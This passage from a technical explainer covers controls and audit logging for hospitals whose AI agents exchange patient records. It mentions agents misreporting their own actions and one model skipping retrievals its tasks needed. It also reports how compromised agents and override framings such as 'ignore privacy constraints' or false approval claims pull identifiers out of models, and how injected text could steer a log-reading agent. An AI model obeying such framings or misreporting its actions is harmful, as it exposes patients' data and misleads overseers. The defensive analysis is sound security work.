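Lee and colleagues describe a check on every retrieval as a stricter rule that an institution may impose on its automated agents, not as a legal test. There is a good case for the rule, since an agent can open charts far faster than a nurse can. But a hospital that imposes it has to decide which facts each clinical task needs. The treatment exemption spares hospitals that decision for good reason, since a clinician often can't tell in advance which part of a patient's history will matter.

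### A stated purpose is only a claim

A hospital might require every request to state its purpose, but the requesting agent fills in that field. If the chart-summary agent releases records whenever the field contains "treatment", a compromised agent only has to write that word to get them.

A lawsuit over records exchanged between organisations may illustrate the problem. In January 2026, Epic, a large supplier of electronic record systems, joined a health IT provider and three health systems in suing Health Gorilla and several of its clients. Health Gorilla connects organisations to TEFCA and Carequality, two national frameworks for exchanging clinical data. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that the clients obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by giving treatment as the purpose of their requests, then used the records for other purposes, such as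 marketing them to lawyers looking for people to join class actions. One client, RavillaMed, allegedly took more than 17,000 records in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent far fewer back to the providers. In announcing the suit, Epic (2026) also alleged that defendants inserted junk data into medical records to make it look as if they were treating patients.

Health Gorilla (2026) rejected the allegations and said it had suspended the connections as soon as it learned of them. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that this was a governance dispute, which the parties should have resolved through existing contractual processes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*).

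One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, has admitted part of what Epic alleged. It acknowledged in March that its business had focused on requesting, reviewing and summarising medical records and providing them to law firms, although it had set out to provide care for chronic conditions. It also said that it had believed this was permissible and that Health Gorilla knew about it. Health Gorilla called the admission "incomplete at best and misleading at worst". Epic's *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog* (2026) reports that a federal judge permanently barred GuardDog from requesting records through either framework and ordered it to delete those it had obtained.

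The claims against Health Gorilla remain allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) notes that the GuardDog judgment does not affect the claims against other defendants. In June, Epic dropped its claims against SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. Olsen's *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (2026) reports that SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records.

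These defendants are companies, not compromised agents, but GuardDog's admission alone shows the weakness, because providers used a framework for patient care to release records to a company that passed them to law firms. However, the National Law Review's *Interoperability Meets Litigation* (2026) reasonably argues that the same data can serve several legitimate purposes over time, and that a disputed reading of "treatment" should not automatically count as fraud. Agents in a hospital will create the same ambiguity, such as when the billing agent reuses a summary that the chart-summary agent prepared for triage.

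A hospital should therefore work out the purpose of a request from its own records, such as an appointment or an open case. The junk-data allegation suggests that the asking agent must also be unable to create those records.

### Removing tools and credentials

An agent without a tool for opening charts cannot be persuaded to open one. In the invented hospital, a nightly program could copy each patient's language from the chart into the appointment book, so the scheduling agent could book interpreters without asking the chart-summary agent. Someone would have to build and maintain that program, and a correction a nurse makes at noon would not reach the scheduling agent until the next day.

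Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a redesign of this kind on an application that writes medical reports. The original version gave a single agent every available tool. The new version divided the work among several agents and limited each to its own list of tools. Kearns ran 500 attack trials on the two versions with five language models. Attacks with goals outside the report itself, such as disclosing data or misusing tools, succeeded in 21.7 per cent of trials against the original and 2.5 per cent against the redesign, which disclosed no patient records.

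The redesign changed several things at once, so the improvement doesn't show how much the tool lists achieved by themselves. Kearns also grouped the attacks by goal only after the tests. The lists apparently didn't harm the agents' work, since report accuracy rose from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent. But 35 attacks still succeeded against the redesign, and 32 of them changed the Covid-19 diagnosis in the report. An agent with few tools can still misreport the data it is allowed to read. A tool list blocks any new tool that a compromised server offers, but it doesn't detect a change in the behaviour of a tool already on the list.

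*Caging the Agents* proposes taking more than tools away. It describes nine agents at a health care technology company and a design with four layers:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the machine it runs on.
- A proxy holds the agent's passwords and access keys, adds them to outgoing requests, and can limit the rate and size of those requests.
- A network policy lets each agent connect only to approved destinations.
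- Labels in the prompt tell the model which text comes from an untrusted source.

The proxy is particularly useful against credential theft, because an attacker who takes over the agent finds no keys to copy. The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is little compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds a model takes to respond.

The evidence for the whole design is thin. Saikat Maiti, who is vice-president of trust at Commure and also runs nFactor Technologies, both created the design and wrote the paper assessing it. The paper takes the eleven cases from the two-week laboratory study *Agents of Chaos* and assigns a layer of the design to each as the defence, but it reports no attack trials. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven cases in the abstract and nine in the text, but the paper's own list supports only eight. Of the other three, one is partially covered, one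 is out of scope, and one is helpful cooperation that needs no defence. Maiti also writes that labelling untrusted text reduced compliance with injected instructions "in our testing", but gives no figures.

The paper also calls the four-layer set-up the "current migration target", so the agents were not yet running under it in full. The paper describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated milestones span only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March 2026. Its most solid finding comes from an audit of the agents' machines. One agent had 12 access keys exposed in a start-up file, and other programs could read the files where two agents kept their credentials. The company fixed these problems on the day it found them, and a hospital could check for the same problems this week.

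None of the four layers determines which patient's data one agent may give another. The paper warns about databases without row and column restrictions, but its layers do not add such restrictions. A question from the scheduling agent to the chart-summary agent would go to an approved destination with valid credentials. The network policy could still make it harder for the attacker to move the answer out of the hospital.

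### Binding each retrieval to a patient and a task

Some agents need the chart tool, but the hospital can restrict what they can access with it, for example by requiring a ticket for every retrieval. When staff register a referral, the referral system issues a ticket that specifies the requesting agent, the patient, the task and an expiry time. The scheduling agent attaches the ticket to its request. The chart-summary agent's retrieval tool then verifies the ticket and takes the patient's record number from it, ignoring any number in the message.

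The wording of the request can no longer change whose chart the tool opens. If the invented hospital issued tickets only for patients with appointments today, a compromised scheduling agent could reach 120 charts instead of 400,000. Tickets also address the confused deputy problem, because the chart-summary agent no longer uses its own broad access on behalf of whoever asks.

The weak point is the source of the ticket. The scheduling agent creates appointments, so if an appointment were enough to produce a ticket, a compromised agent could book one for any patient, read the chart and cancel it a minute later. The ticket should therefore depend on an event the scheduling agent can't create, such as a referral that a clerk has registered or a call that the telephone system has logged. A booking without such an event would go to a person.

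The main drawback is the time this takes that person. Patients arrive without referrals, and records often lag behind events on a busy ward. The hospital would also need an exception for emergencies and would have to change every system that issues or checks tickets. Tickets also don't limit how much an agent can learn about a patient they cover, so a compromised scheduling agent could still request the full medication history of all 120 patients.

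### Returning fixed fields instead of free text

The hospital can limit what a reply contains by replacing an open request, such as "summarise this chart", with a function that returns a fixed set of fields. For an interpreter booking, the function might return only a language code and whether the patient needs sign language. Because a program fills in the fields, the asking agent can't manipulate a model into revealing more, and there is no written summary that could include an unrelated diagnosis.

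Where possible, each field should accept only values from a short list. A field for "other notes" would allow free text again. Yes-or-no fields also need care, because confirming a diagnosis discloses it.

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), short for Minimum-Necessary Communication, tested a more flexible version of this idea. Designers write a set of possible replies to each kind of request in advance, ranging from a full explanation to a bare result. The system discards replies that would not let the recipient finish its task and sends the least risky of the rest. For example, if one agent knows that someone is unavailable on Tuesday because of a medical appointment, the agent arranging the meeting receives only a time that works.

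Each reply also carries a contract that specifies the recipient, the purpose, the permitted fields, how long the reply remains valid, where the recipient may forward it and whether an agent may store it in memory. A program called a reference monitor enforces these limits whenever an agent sends, stores or retrieves the reply. Anything an agent derives from the reply is subject to the same limits or tighter ones.

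The main test ran 200 scenarios on each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When agents shared information freely, an attacker who could read their internal messages was 32.6 percentage points more accurate at guessing private facts than one who saw only the public output. MNC reduced this advantage to 3.5 points. It also raised the share of tasks completed from 37.3 to 56.7 per cent. This may be because small models cope better with short messages. If so, a larger model would gain less.

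A simpler control, which returned only a brief receipt, reduced the attacker's advantage to the same 3.5 points. Most of the protection at the moment of disclosure therefore seems to come from the fixed form of the reply, which a hospital could adopt without the rest of the system. The contract helps after disclosure by restricting how the reply is used. In a separate test with identical replies, a method that only rewrote text allowed 99.9 per cent of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding a reply or keeping it past its expiry. MNC allowed 0.4 per cent and still delivered 99.6 per cent of authorised messages. But these limits apply only to software that runs behind the monitor, so an attacker who uses stolen credentials from another machine can keep a reply indefinitely.

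Fixed fields reduce task completion more when a task requires private details. Xu and colleagues built 400 such cases for MNC, in which a brief receipt was not always enough. Free sharing completed 86.5 per cent of them but exposed forbidden information in 58.4 per cent. MNC cut exposure to 4.2 per cent, but completion fell to 68.4 per cent. Completion recovered to 80.4 per cent when the system capped total disclosure and could hand difficult cases to a trusted program, which worked with the private data and returned only a result. The system handed over 41.6 per cent of cases. Triage probably resembles this test more than the first one, because whether a patient takes blood thinners can be both private and essential.

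The hospital also has to write the possible replies, and MNC can only choose the best of those it has. A medication list that omits blood thinners is unsafe, while one that includes every medication protects very little of the patient's data. People who know the work can draft the replies from the lists of necessary fields they wrote for the leak test. Someone must update the replies whenever a task changes, and unusual questions will go to staff.

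A small experiment in the same paper supports letting a program write the reply. Across 50 scenarios, agents completed every task when a program assembled the reply from the authorised fields, but only 64 per cent when a model wrote out the permitted information, because the model made formatting and copying mistakes. The researchers detected no leaks in either condition.

### Putting a gate before retrieval

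Fixed fields suit requests that the hospital can anticipate. For other requests, the hospital can use a gate, which is a check outside the answering agent that approves or refuses each retrieval before it runs. A gate stops data before it reaches the answering agent's memory, whereas the guardian agent in *The Trust Paradox* checked replies that were ready to send.

Lee and colleagues tested gates in the second part of their study of silent access. They ran 22,000 trials for each of 17 combinations of model and phrasing, or 374,000 in total. Three models were tested with five phrasings and the other two with only one. The agent had three tools. One returned ten kinds of identifier, such as name, address and insurance number, and the other two returned clinical details and laboratory results without identifiers. Four of the nine tasks, such as finding a record number, required identifiers,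 while the other five, such as assessing kidney function, did not. The researchers could therefore count how often an agent retrieved identifiers unnecessarily and how often it failed to retrieve them when the task required them.

The gate test used 5,188 retrievals that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest of four policies. Of these, 1,356 were needless and 3,832 were necessary. The researchers applied three gates to the same retrievals. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged its own proposals in the first, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them in the second, and the third was a fixed rule based on the type of task. No gate could see the patient data.

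| Gate | Needless retrievals allowed | Necessary retrievals refused | Trials with silent access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | None | 3.72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 1.3% | About 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are close to the best results a gate could achieve, because the researchers gave every gate the criterion they had used to label the tasks. The fixed rule scored perfectly because it consisted of those labels. A hospital would have no such labels, so it would have to write a criterion for its own tasks, and its clinicians would disagree about some of them. The researchers based their labels on clinical guidelines, and no clinician reviewed the labels.

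The test also differed from an attack between agents because the pressure came from a user's wording and the tools answered every request. Lee and colleagues did not test text injected through documents, repeated attempts or ways around a refusal. They measured false refusals only for plain and urgent requests, and every retrieval came from a single model.

Even so, the errors suggest how to build a gate. All the needless retrievals that DeepSeek's gate allowed came from requests to ignore privacy constraints. The gates that used a model read the user's request, so such requests could influence them as well as the agent they were checking. A hospital could give its gate the ticket, the tool call and the type of task, but not the requesting agent's explanation. If the type of task is known, Lee and colleagues consider a fixed rule sufficient. A model is needed only to infer the purpose from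 free text, and it adds a call to each retrieval and a second system that handles the request.

False refusals will annoy staff and can harm patients. If the triage agent in the invented hospital makes 900 necessary look-ups a day, a gate with the two models' error rates would refuse between 5 and 11 of them. Lee and colleagues recommend a way to override a refusal, with a record of who vouched for it, because people may look for ways around a block that has no exceptions. A member of staff should have to approve each override, because a compromised agent would approve its own.

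### Instructing the model

The cheapest control is a sentence in the answering agent's instructions. Lee and colleagues compared four levels of instruction:

- a prompt that urged the agent to gather everything it could with every tool
- an ordinary prompt for a diagnostic assistant, with no privacy policy
- an instruction to access identifiers only when strictly necessary
- an institutional policy, based on the minimum necessary standard, that designated the identifier tool as restricted

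Only the last two restricted access, although the tool's description always said it was for tasks that required identifiers. The researchers also framed the requests in seven ways. One was a plain request, and in the other six the user posed as a senior medical auditor, demanded a standard data format, claimed an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, told it to retrieve the full record first, or falsely claimed that someone had approved every tool call.

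Stricter instructions substantially reduced both needless retrievals and silent access. The three models that often made needless retrievals did so in 13.8–96.9 per cent of trials when urged to gather everything, and in 1.3–6.7 per cent under the strictest policy. Silent access fell from 5.8–29.4 per cent to 1.1–6.2 per cent. With a plain request, either of the two restrictive instructions eliminated silent access.

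A compromised agent, however, can choose its wording. Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access came from users who told the agent to override the policy or claimed to have approval. False claims of approval, which caused the most needless retrieval overall, led to silent access under that policy in 38.2 per cent of trials with Qwen3.6-Plus, 12 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro and none with GPT-OSS-120b. Telling GPT-OSS-120b to ignore privacy constraints, however, led to silent access in 7.6 per cent of trials. A hospital that screened for only one kind of wording would therefore protect some models but not others.

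The other two models did much better. GPT-5.5 retrieved identifiers needlessly in 20.9 per cent of trials when urged to gather everything, in 0.5 per cent without a policy, and never otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so, but when told to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4 per cent of the retrievals that its tasks required, or about 300 of the 2,000 trials in which an identifier was itself the answer. In a hospital, it might fail to confirm a patient's date of birth before giving out a test result.

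Each of these two models was tested only once, and the reasoning settings differed between models, so the comparison is only a rough guide to which model to buy. A hospital should still write the instruction, because doing so takes almost no effort and removes most needless retrieval on ordinary requests. It should then count how often the agent skips a necessary look-up.

### Limiting how much an agent can collect in total

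A compromised agent can follow the rules on every request and still collect a lot of patient data over a month. A query budget limits the total. For charts, the useful unit is the number of different patients an agent has asked about, because an attacker can get many fields in one message or spread a few over many.

Suppose the invented hospital gives the scheduling agent a budget of 150 different patients a day, 30 more than its usual 120. An attacker who sent one request a second could cover all 400,000 patients in less than five days without the budget, but would need more than seven years with it. The budget is much better at preventing bulk theft than at protecting particular patients, such as celebrities, because an attacker can still look up 30 people a day, or about 900 a month, without disturbing the real appointments.

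The hospital has to keep one count of patients for the original asker across all the answering agents. If each of the other four agents separately allowed the scheduling agent 150 patients, it could ask about 600 in total. The limit needs some slack for days when a clinic floods and has to move all its appointments, but an attacker can use that slack too. An attacker could also use up the whole limit by nine in the morning to stop the scheduling agent from working. Requests beyond the limit should go to a person, so that bookings continue while someone finds out what happened.

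Counting patients ignores how sensitive each answer is. A version of MNC instead estimates how much each reply adds to what the recipient could infer, and stops when the sum reaches a limit. Reducing the limit from 1.0 to 0.1 on its risk scale cut the attacker's advantage from 4.8 to 1.2 percentage points, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent and raised the share in which the system declined to answer from 5.2 to 24.6 per cent. Raising the limit to 2.0 increased leakage without completing more tasks. The method depends on accurate estimates, and the paper's results for this version are not entirely consistent. At the recommended limit of 0.5, it completed 54.8 per cent of tasks in this test, compared with 47.3 per cent in the main comparison.

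Counts of patients allow a stronger guarantee, known as differential privacy. A program adds random noise to each count so that no single patient's record can change the probability of any answer by much. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one patient's record, M the program that answers, and S any set of possible answers. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

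P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. The noise is centred on zero and is rarely large.

In the earlier ward example, an attacker subtracted a count of 11 from a count of 12 to learn that a man had HIV. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and moves a count by no more than 6 in 95 per cent of answers. The attacker might see 14 and 10, or 11 and 13, and the difference would reveal little about the man. Even an attacker who knew every other patient's diagnosis, and started with a 50 per cent chance that the man had HIV, could become at most 62 per cent sure, because e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62.

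Repeated questions weaken this protection because the values of ε add up. If the program adds fresh noise each time, the limits become:

| Noisy counts that include the man | Total ε | Highest certainty the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% |

Noisy counts therefore need a budget as well. The hospital might set a total ε of 2, which allows four such counts, and refuse new ones after that. It can repeat a stored answer to an identical question without using any of the budget, since the attacker learns nothing more. All agents must share one budget, or an attacker could put four questions to each of them. Legitimate users draw on it too, so a few reports on HIV in the ward could exhaust it before an attacker asks anything.

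Noise works for counts because people usually want to know about the group. An error of 6 in a hospital-wide count of 1,812 rarely matters, but the same error makes a ward count of 12 almost useless. A chart, however, is about one patient, whose data is what the noise has to hide. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient is allergic to penicillin. If the program must answer yes or no with ε = 0.5, and be equally reliable for patients with and without the allergy, it can be right at most 62 per cent of the time.

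## Logging requests between agents

To count how many patients an agent has asked about, a hospital has to know which agent made each original request. The usual access log doesn't show this, because it records only the account that opened the chart. If one agent opens charts for all the others, every entry lists that agent's account.

### One request in two logs

Suppose the compromised scheduling agent in the invented hospital asks the triage agent how soon a patient needs an appointment, and adds that the patient's history would help. The triage agent passes the question to the chart-summary agent, which opens the chart. The patient has an open triage case and an appointment today, so every agent in the chain has permission to ask. The record system then logs one line (all values in this example are invented):

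| Time | Account | Action | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:09 | Chart-summary agent | Opened chart | P-20417 |

The log line is accurate but doesn't help an investigator find the attacker. If the chart-summary agent opens 2,000 charts a day, the log has 2,000 such lines, and nothing marks the ones that began with a request from the scheduling agent. Comparing their times with a message log helps only when traffic is light. If three requests reach the chart-summary agent in the same second, their times don't show which request led to which look-up.

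The hospital can fix this by logging every step of a request under one shared identifier. For the step in which the chart-summary agent opens the chart and replies to triage, the new entry might look like this:

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | 7f3a-91c2 | The hospital's message relay, at the first request |
| Original requester | Scheduling agent | Access token |
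| Agents in the chain | Scheduling, triage, chart summary | Access token |
| Task | Referral R-881 | The referral system's ticket |
| Stated purpose | Treatment | The scheduling agent |
| Patient | P-20417 | The referral system's ticket |
| Fields retrieved | Diagnoses, medications, allergies | Record system |
| Fields passed on | Diagnoses and medications, to triage | Message relay |
| Gate's decision | Approved under rule 12 | Gate |

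The message relay is a program that carries all messages between agents. When the triage agent replies to a request from the scheduling agent, the relay writes a second entry with the same identifier as the entry for the request. The second entry shows that the triage agent sent an urgency code and the list of medications. The scheduling agent needed only the code, so the two entries together show that it started the request and received a list it had no use for.

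The stated purpose is the only value in the entry that comes from the asking agent, so an investigator should read it as a claim. *Epic flags improper access to Michigan Medicine patient records*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes what can happen when nobody checks such claims. Michigan Medicine, an academic medical centre, notified about 551 patients that outside companies might have obtained their records through a national exchange without proper authorization. In some cases, its review found no treatment-related reason for the request. If the log records the ticket next to the purpose, a reviewer can check the claim without reconstructing the case.

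The log needs to list the fields an agent retrieved separately from those it disclosed, or it will not show data that the agent read but did not pass on. The relay must record disclosures at every hop, because AgentLeak showed that checks on final outputs miss most leaks in messages between agents. Refused requests also need to be logged, even though no data was sent.

### Recording the chain in FHIR

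Hospitals don't have to invent a format for these entries. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data from the organisation HL7, defines a record type called AuditEvent for security-relevant events, including someone reading a chart. Release 5 of FHIR has a place for most of the fields:

| Log field | Place in AuditEvent, release 5 |
|---|---|
| Shared identifier | An `entity` that holds the request's identifier |
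| Original requester | The `agent` marked as `requestor` |
| Agents in the chain | Further `agent` entries |
| Task | `basedOn` |
| Stated purpose | `authorization` |
| Patient | `patient` |
| Fields retrieved or passed on | `detail` lines under an `entity` |
| Gate's decision | `outcome`, with the rule under the agent's `policy` |

Many US hospitals still use release 4, which has no separate elements for the patient or the task, so they must record both as entities. In either release, the hospital must also choose its own names for the retrieved fields and use them consistently. If one vendor writes "meds" and another writes "medication list", a search for one term will miss records that use the other.

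AuditEvent was built for simpler events than a chain of requests between agents. It can mark one participant as the initiator and list the others, but the order of the list has no defined meaning, so an entry that names the scheduling, triage and chart summary agents doesn't establish whether triage queried chart summary or the reverse. The hospital can add its own extension to record the order, or write one AuditEvent per request and link them through the shared identifier. The second option produces more entries, but other software can read them without supporting a custom extension.

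A second FHIR record type, Provenance, describes how a piece of data came to exist. It can name the data's source, the agent that produced it and the party that agent acted for. AuditEvent has no element for that last party. If the triage agent saves the chart summary in its case notes, a Provenance record can show that the chart-summary agent made it from a particular chart on behalf of the triage agent. If the billing agent reads the note a month later, an investigator can trace the summary back to the first request. But Provenance has to point to a stored record, so it doesn't cover unsaved messages between agents.

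### Tokens that name every agent

The log entry takes the requester and the chain from an access token, a signed file that a program presents to prove what it may do. OAuth, the most common standard for such tokens, has an extension called Token Exchange (RFC 8693) that can carry a chain of delegation. In the example, it would work like this:

1. The hospital's authorization server issues the scheduling agent a token that names it as the subject.
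2. The scheduling agent sends the token to triage with its question.
3. Triage returns the token to the server and receives a new one for use with the chart-summary agent. The subject is still scheduling, but the new token names triage as the actor.
4. The chart-summary agent makes the same exchange before it opens the chart. Its token for the record system names scheduling as the subject and chart summary as the current actor, with triage nested inside as the earlier one.

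The server signs each token, so the triage agent can't replace the scheduling agent's name with another. The record system can copy the whole chain of agent names from the token into its log without asking any agent.

Token Exchange also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the subject and not the agent using it. A hospital has to turn this option off for its agents. Under the standard, a program that receives a token can log the earlier actors named in it but must not use them to decide access. The authorization server therefore has to apply the rule that a request should have only the permissions every agent in the chain holds, by writing the reduced permissions into the token when it issues it.

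An agent can still break the chain by starting a new request under its own name. If the triage agent has standing permission to request charts, it can respond to the scheduling agent's question by requesting the chart with a token that names only the triage agent. This needn't be malicious, since a developer may have found it easier to program. To prevent it, the server can refuse to issue the triage agent a chart token unless it presents either the token of the agent that asked or a ticket for its own work.

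### Following a request with a trace

The shared identifier can come from distributed tracing, a technique engineers use to find slow or failing steps in systems made of many programs. Under the W3C's Trace Context standard, each web request carries a header with two identifiers. The 32-character trace identifier stays the same from the first program to the last, and a shorter one identifies the step that sent the request. Every program records both, and software can then reconstruct the order of the steps as a tree.

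The header is unsigned. A compromised agent can drop the trace identifier, invent a new one or reuse one from a legitimate request, so the message relay should assign the identifier and reject any value that an agent supplies. The token provides a partial check, because a token that names three agents should belong to a trace with at least three steps.

Tracing systems often keep only a sample of requests to save storage. Keeping one request in a hundred is enough to find a slow database, but it would lose 99 per cent of the look-ups an investigator needs. The hospital should therefore copy the trace identifier into the audit log for every request, rather than rely on the tracing system for investigations.

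Even when requests have identifiers, the log can fail to link a request to an earlier look-up if the agent kept the data in memory. Suppose a triage agent stores a chart summary on Monday and sends it to a scheduling agent on Thursday. Thursday's request has a new identifier and involves no look-up, so the two events appear unrelated. If the triage agent stores Monday's identifier with the summary, Thursday's log entry can include it.

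### What A2A and MCP leave to the hospital

A2A 1.0 and the July 2026 version of MCP are protocols for general business use, and neither requires a request to specify the original requester, the agents in between, the purpose or the patient. Two products can therefore both comply and still produce logs that a hospital can't link to each other.

A2A gives each task an identifier and can group related tasks under a second identifier. These connect the messages between the scheduling and triage agents. But when the triage agent opens a new task with the chart-summary agent, the protocol doesn't require it to reuse either identifier. MCP keeps no session, so anything that links two tool calls has to be included in the calls themselves.

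MCP's authorization rules also forbid a server from forwarding the token it received to another service, because the server could then use the caller's authority in places the caller never intended. But if a developer responds by giving the server its own password for the record system, that system no longer receives the caller's name. The server can preserve the name by exchanging the token for a new one instead.

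Both protocols let developers attach extra data to a message, and a hospital can put the missing fields there. It should agree on the fields' names and format with all its vendors before it buys, and test whether the fields are still intact after a message passes through three agents from different suppliers. It should trust anything an agent writes there about itself no more than it trusts a stated purpose.

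### Full messages or only the fields

A hospital also has to decide whether to keep the text of the messages. The text shows which medications were sent to the scheduling agent and how the attacker asked for them, whereas a list of fields shows only that medications were sent. The text also shows disclosures that a list can miss, such as a reply of "yes, that matches" to a diagnosis the attacker supplied.

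Logging the full text of agents' responses creates a second store of patient data. If the chart-summary agent sends 2,000 summaries a day and the hospital keeps them for 90 days, the log will hold 180,000 summaries, which an attacker with access to the log can read without querying any agent.

A reasonable compromise is to keep every request's fields for years and its encrypted text in a separate store for a few months. Deleting the text after 30 days would be too soon for some investigations. OpenAI didn't notice the June break-in at the Medicare portal until August, by which time the relevant messages would have been gone. Someone must also be able to suspend deletion when an investigation starts.

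Logging only the names of the fields in a message requires knowing what the message contained. A program that fills in fixed fields can log their names exactly, but when an agent writes free text, another model has to identify the fields, and it will miss some. A hospital that can't use fixed fields for a link therefore has more reason to keep that link's messages in full.

A log without message text still has to refer to patients, and it can do so with a pseudonym for each record number. If each patient always has the same pseudonym, a program can still count how many patients an agent has asked about. An ordinary hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the number, is too weak for this because an attacker could hash all 400,000 record numbers in the invented hospital in about a second and match the results. A keyed hash prevents this if the key is stored away from the log. Pseudonyms do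 not make the log anonymous, because an entry about a rare disease at a particular time may still identify someone.

### Who may read the log

Security staff can usually work with pseudonyms, since they are looking for unusual patterns. The privacy officer, who has to notify patients after a breach, needs a way to turn pseudonyms back into names. Opening the stored messages could require two people, and the system should log each time someone opens them.

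None of the five working agents needs to read the log, which would show a compromised agent what the gate had approved and which requests had drawn attention. A hospital may want a separate AI agent to search the log, because no person can read thousands of entries a day. That agent would have data about every patient in the log, so it belongs on the access map like any other agent. It would also read text that an attacker may have written. For example, a compromised scheduling agent could put an instruction in a request's stated purpose, and the log-reading agent might obey it. Limiting the stated purpose to a short list of codes would prevent this, but stored messages could still contain instructions.

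### Keeping agents from altering the log

The relay, the gate, the authorization server and the record system should each write their own log entries to append-only storage, with credentials that no agent can access. Agents should not write any of the log. *Agents of Chaos* showed that even uncompromised agents can misreport what they did, and an attacker has a reason to make a compromised agent do so.

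A hash chain makes later tampering visible. Let eᵢ be the i-th entry, H a hash function, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of text. The log stores with each entry the value

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Each value depends on the one before it, so changing entry 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every value after it. An attacker with full control of the storage could recalculate these values, or delete the last hundred entries and leave an intact but shorter chain. The hospital should therefore copy the latest value and the number of entries to a separate system every few minutes. An attacker who then rewrites older entries can't make the chain match the copy.

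A hash chain protects only the entries in the log. To find missing entries, the hospital can compare counts from two independent systems. If the record system shows 1,212 chart openings by the chart-summary agent but the gate approved 1,205, seven retrievals bypassed the gate. The comparison fails when the record system doesn't log an access, which Epic found could happen in its own software.

### Epic's unlogged access to patient records

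Certain configurations of MyChart, Epic's patient portal, could let someone view patient records without leaving an entry in the audit trail, Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, told The New York Times (PYMNTS, *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*). Epic found the flaws with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, while testing how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records. Martin had confirmed in August that Epic was taking part in Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme built around Mythos (Fierce Healthcare, *More tidbits from Epic UGM*).

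The Times published its report on 30 September 2026, and most of the coverage followed in October. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, had disclosed the flaws at a conference in September. Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026) reports that she said Epic had paused hundreds of projects to fix them and that the security work would take about six more weeks. A day after her disclosure, a spokeswoman said that Epic's development schedule had not changed since the company presented it to customers in August. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the August schedule already included the pause.

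Epic hasn't disclosed the exact nature of the flaws, according to SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns*. The tests also didn't establish whether an intruder could change records as well as read them. In an interview recounted in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026), Times reporter Christopher Rowland explained that changing records would be worse because a hacker could delete penicillin allergies from thousands of charts, and nobody would know which ones.

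Neither Faulkner nor Epic reported an actual attack or leak, but one could have gone unnoticed because an intruder who used this flaw would have left nothing in the log that a hospital would normally check. Traces might remain elsewhere, such as in network or database logs. Nothing published links the flaws to requests between a hospital's own agents, so the case doesn't show that compromised agents have carried out this kind of attack or could do so through MyChart.

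It does show that a hospital can't treat the record system's log as complete. According to Infobae, more than 320 million patient records are managed through MyChart, and the hospitals, not Epic, are responsible for the data. A hospital that uses MyChart should ask Epic whether its configuration was affected, when the fix took effect, and which other logs could reveal earlier access. A gate with its own log would record what the agents retrieve even if the record system doesn't, but it wouldn't record an outsider who entered through the portal.

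### What US law requires

HIPAA's Security Rule already requires health organisations to have audit controls, which are mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*). They must also give each user a unique name or number, and allow access only to people or software programs with granted rights. The section doesn't state whether each program needs its own identifier, so it doesn't clearly prohibit several agents from sharing one account.

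The rule doesn't specify which data the controls must collect or how often someone must review the reports, according to a document distributed by Ordr, a security company. The organisation decides both based on its risk analysis and technical capabilities. A log that shows only the chart-summary agent might therefore comply, but it would be harder to defend if the hospital's risk analysis had identified requests between agents as a risk.

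In 2011, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed letting patients request a report of everyone who had accessed their information. Bloomberg Law's *The HIPAA Accounting NPRM and the Future of Health Care Privacy* objected that HHS was wrong to presume its own Security Rule already required organisations to track every access. It also disputed that turning audit logs into a report for each patient would be a simple clerical task. Requests between agents would make useful reports even harder to produce, since a patient would learn almost nothing from a list of accesses by "chart-summary agent".

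In January 2025, HHS proposed stricter requirements in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Changes in 2025* (2025), organisations would have to monitor all activity in the relevant systems in real time, identify signs of unauthorized activity and alert staff. The proposal would also require technical controls that distinguish users and technology assets with permission to access a system from those without it. "Technology assets" would probably include the software an agent runs on.

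More than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal, citing its cost and short deadlines. In March 2026, Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said the office was still reviewing 4,700 public comments and had not decided which changes to adopt, if any. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that she still urged organisations to keep reducing their cyber risks.

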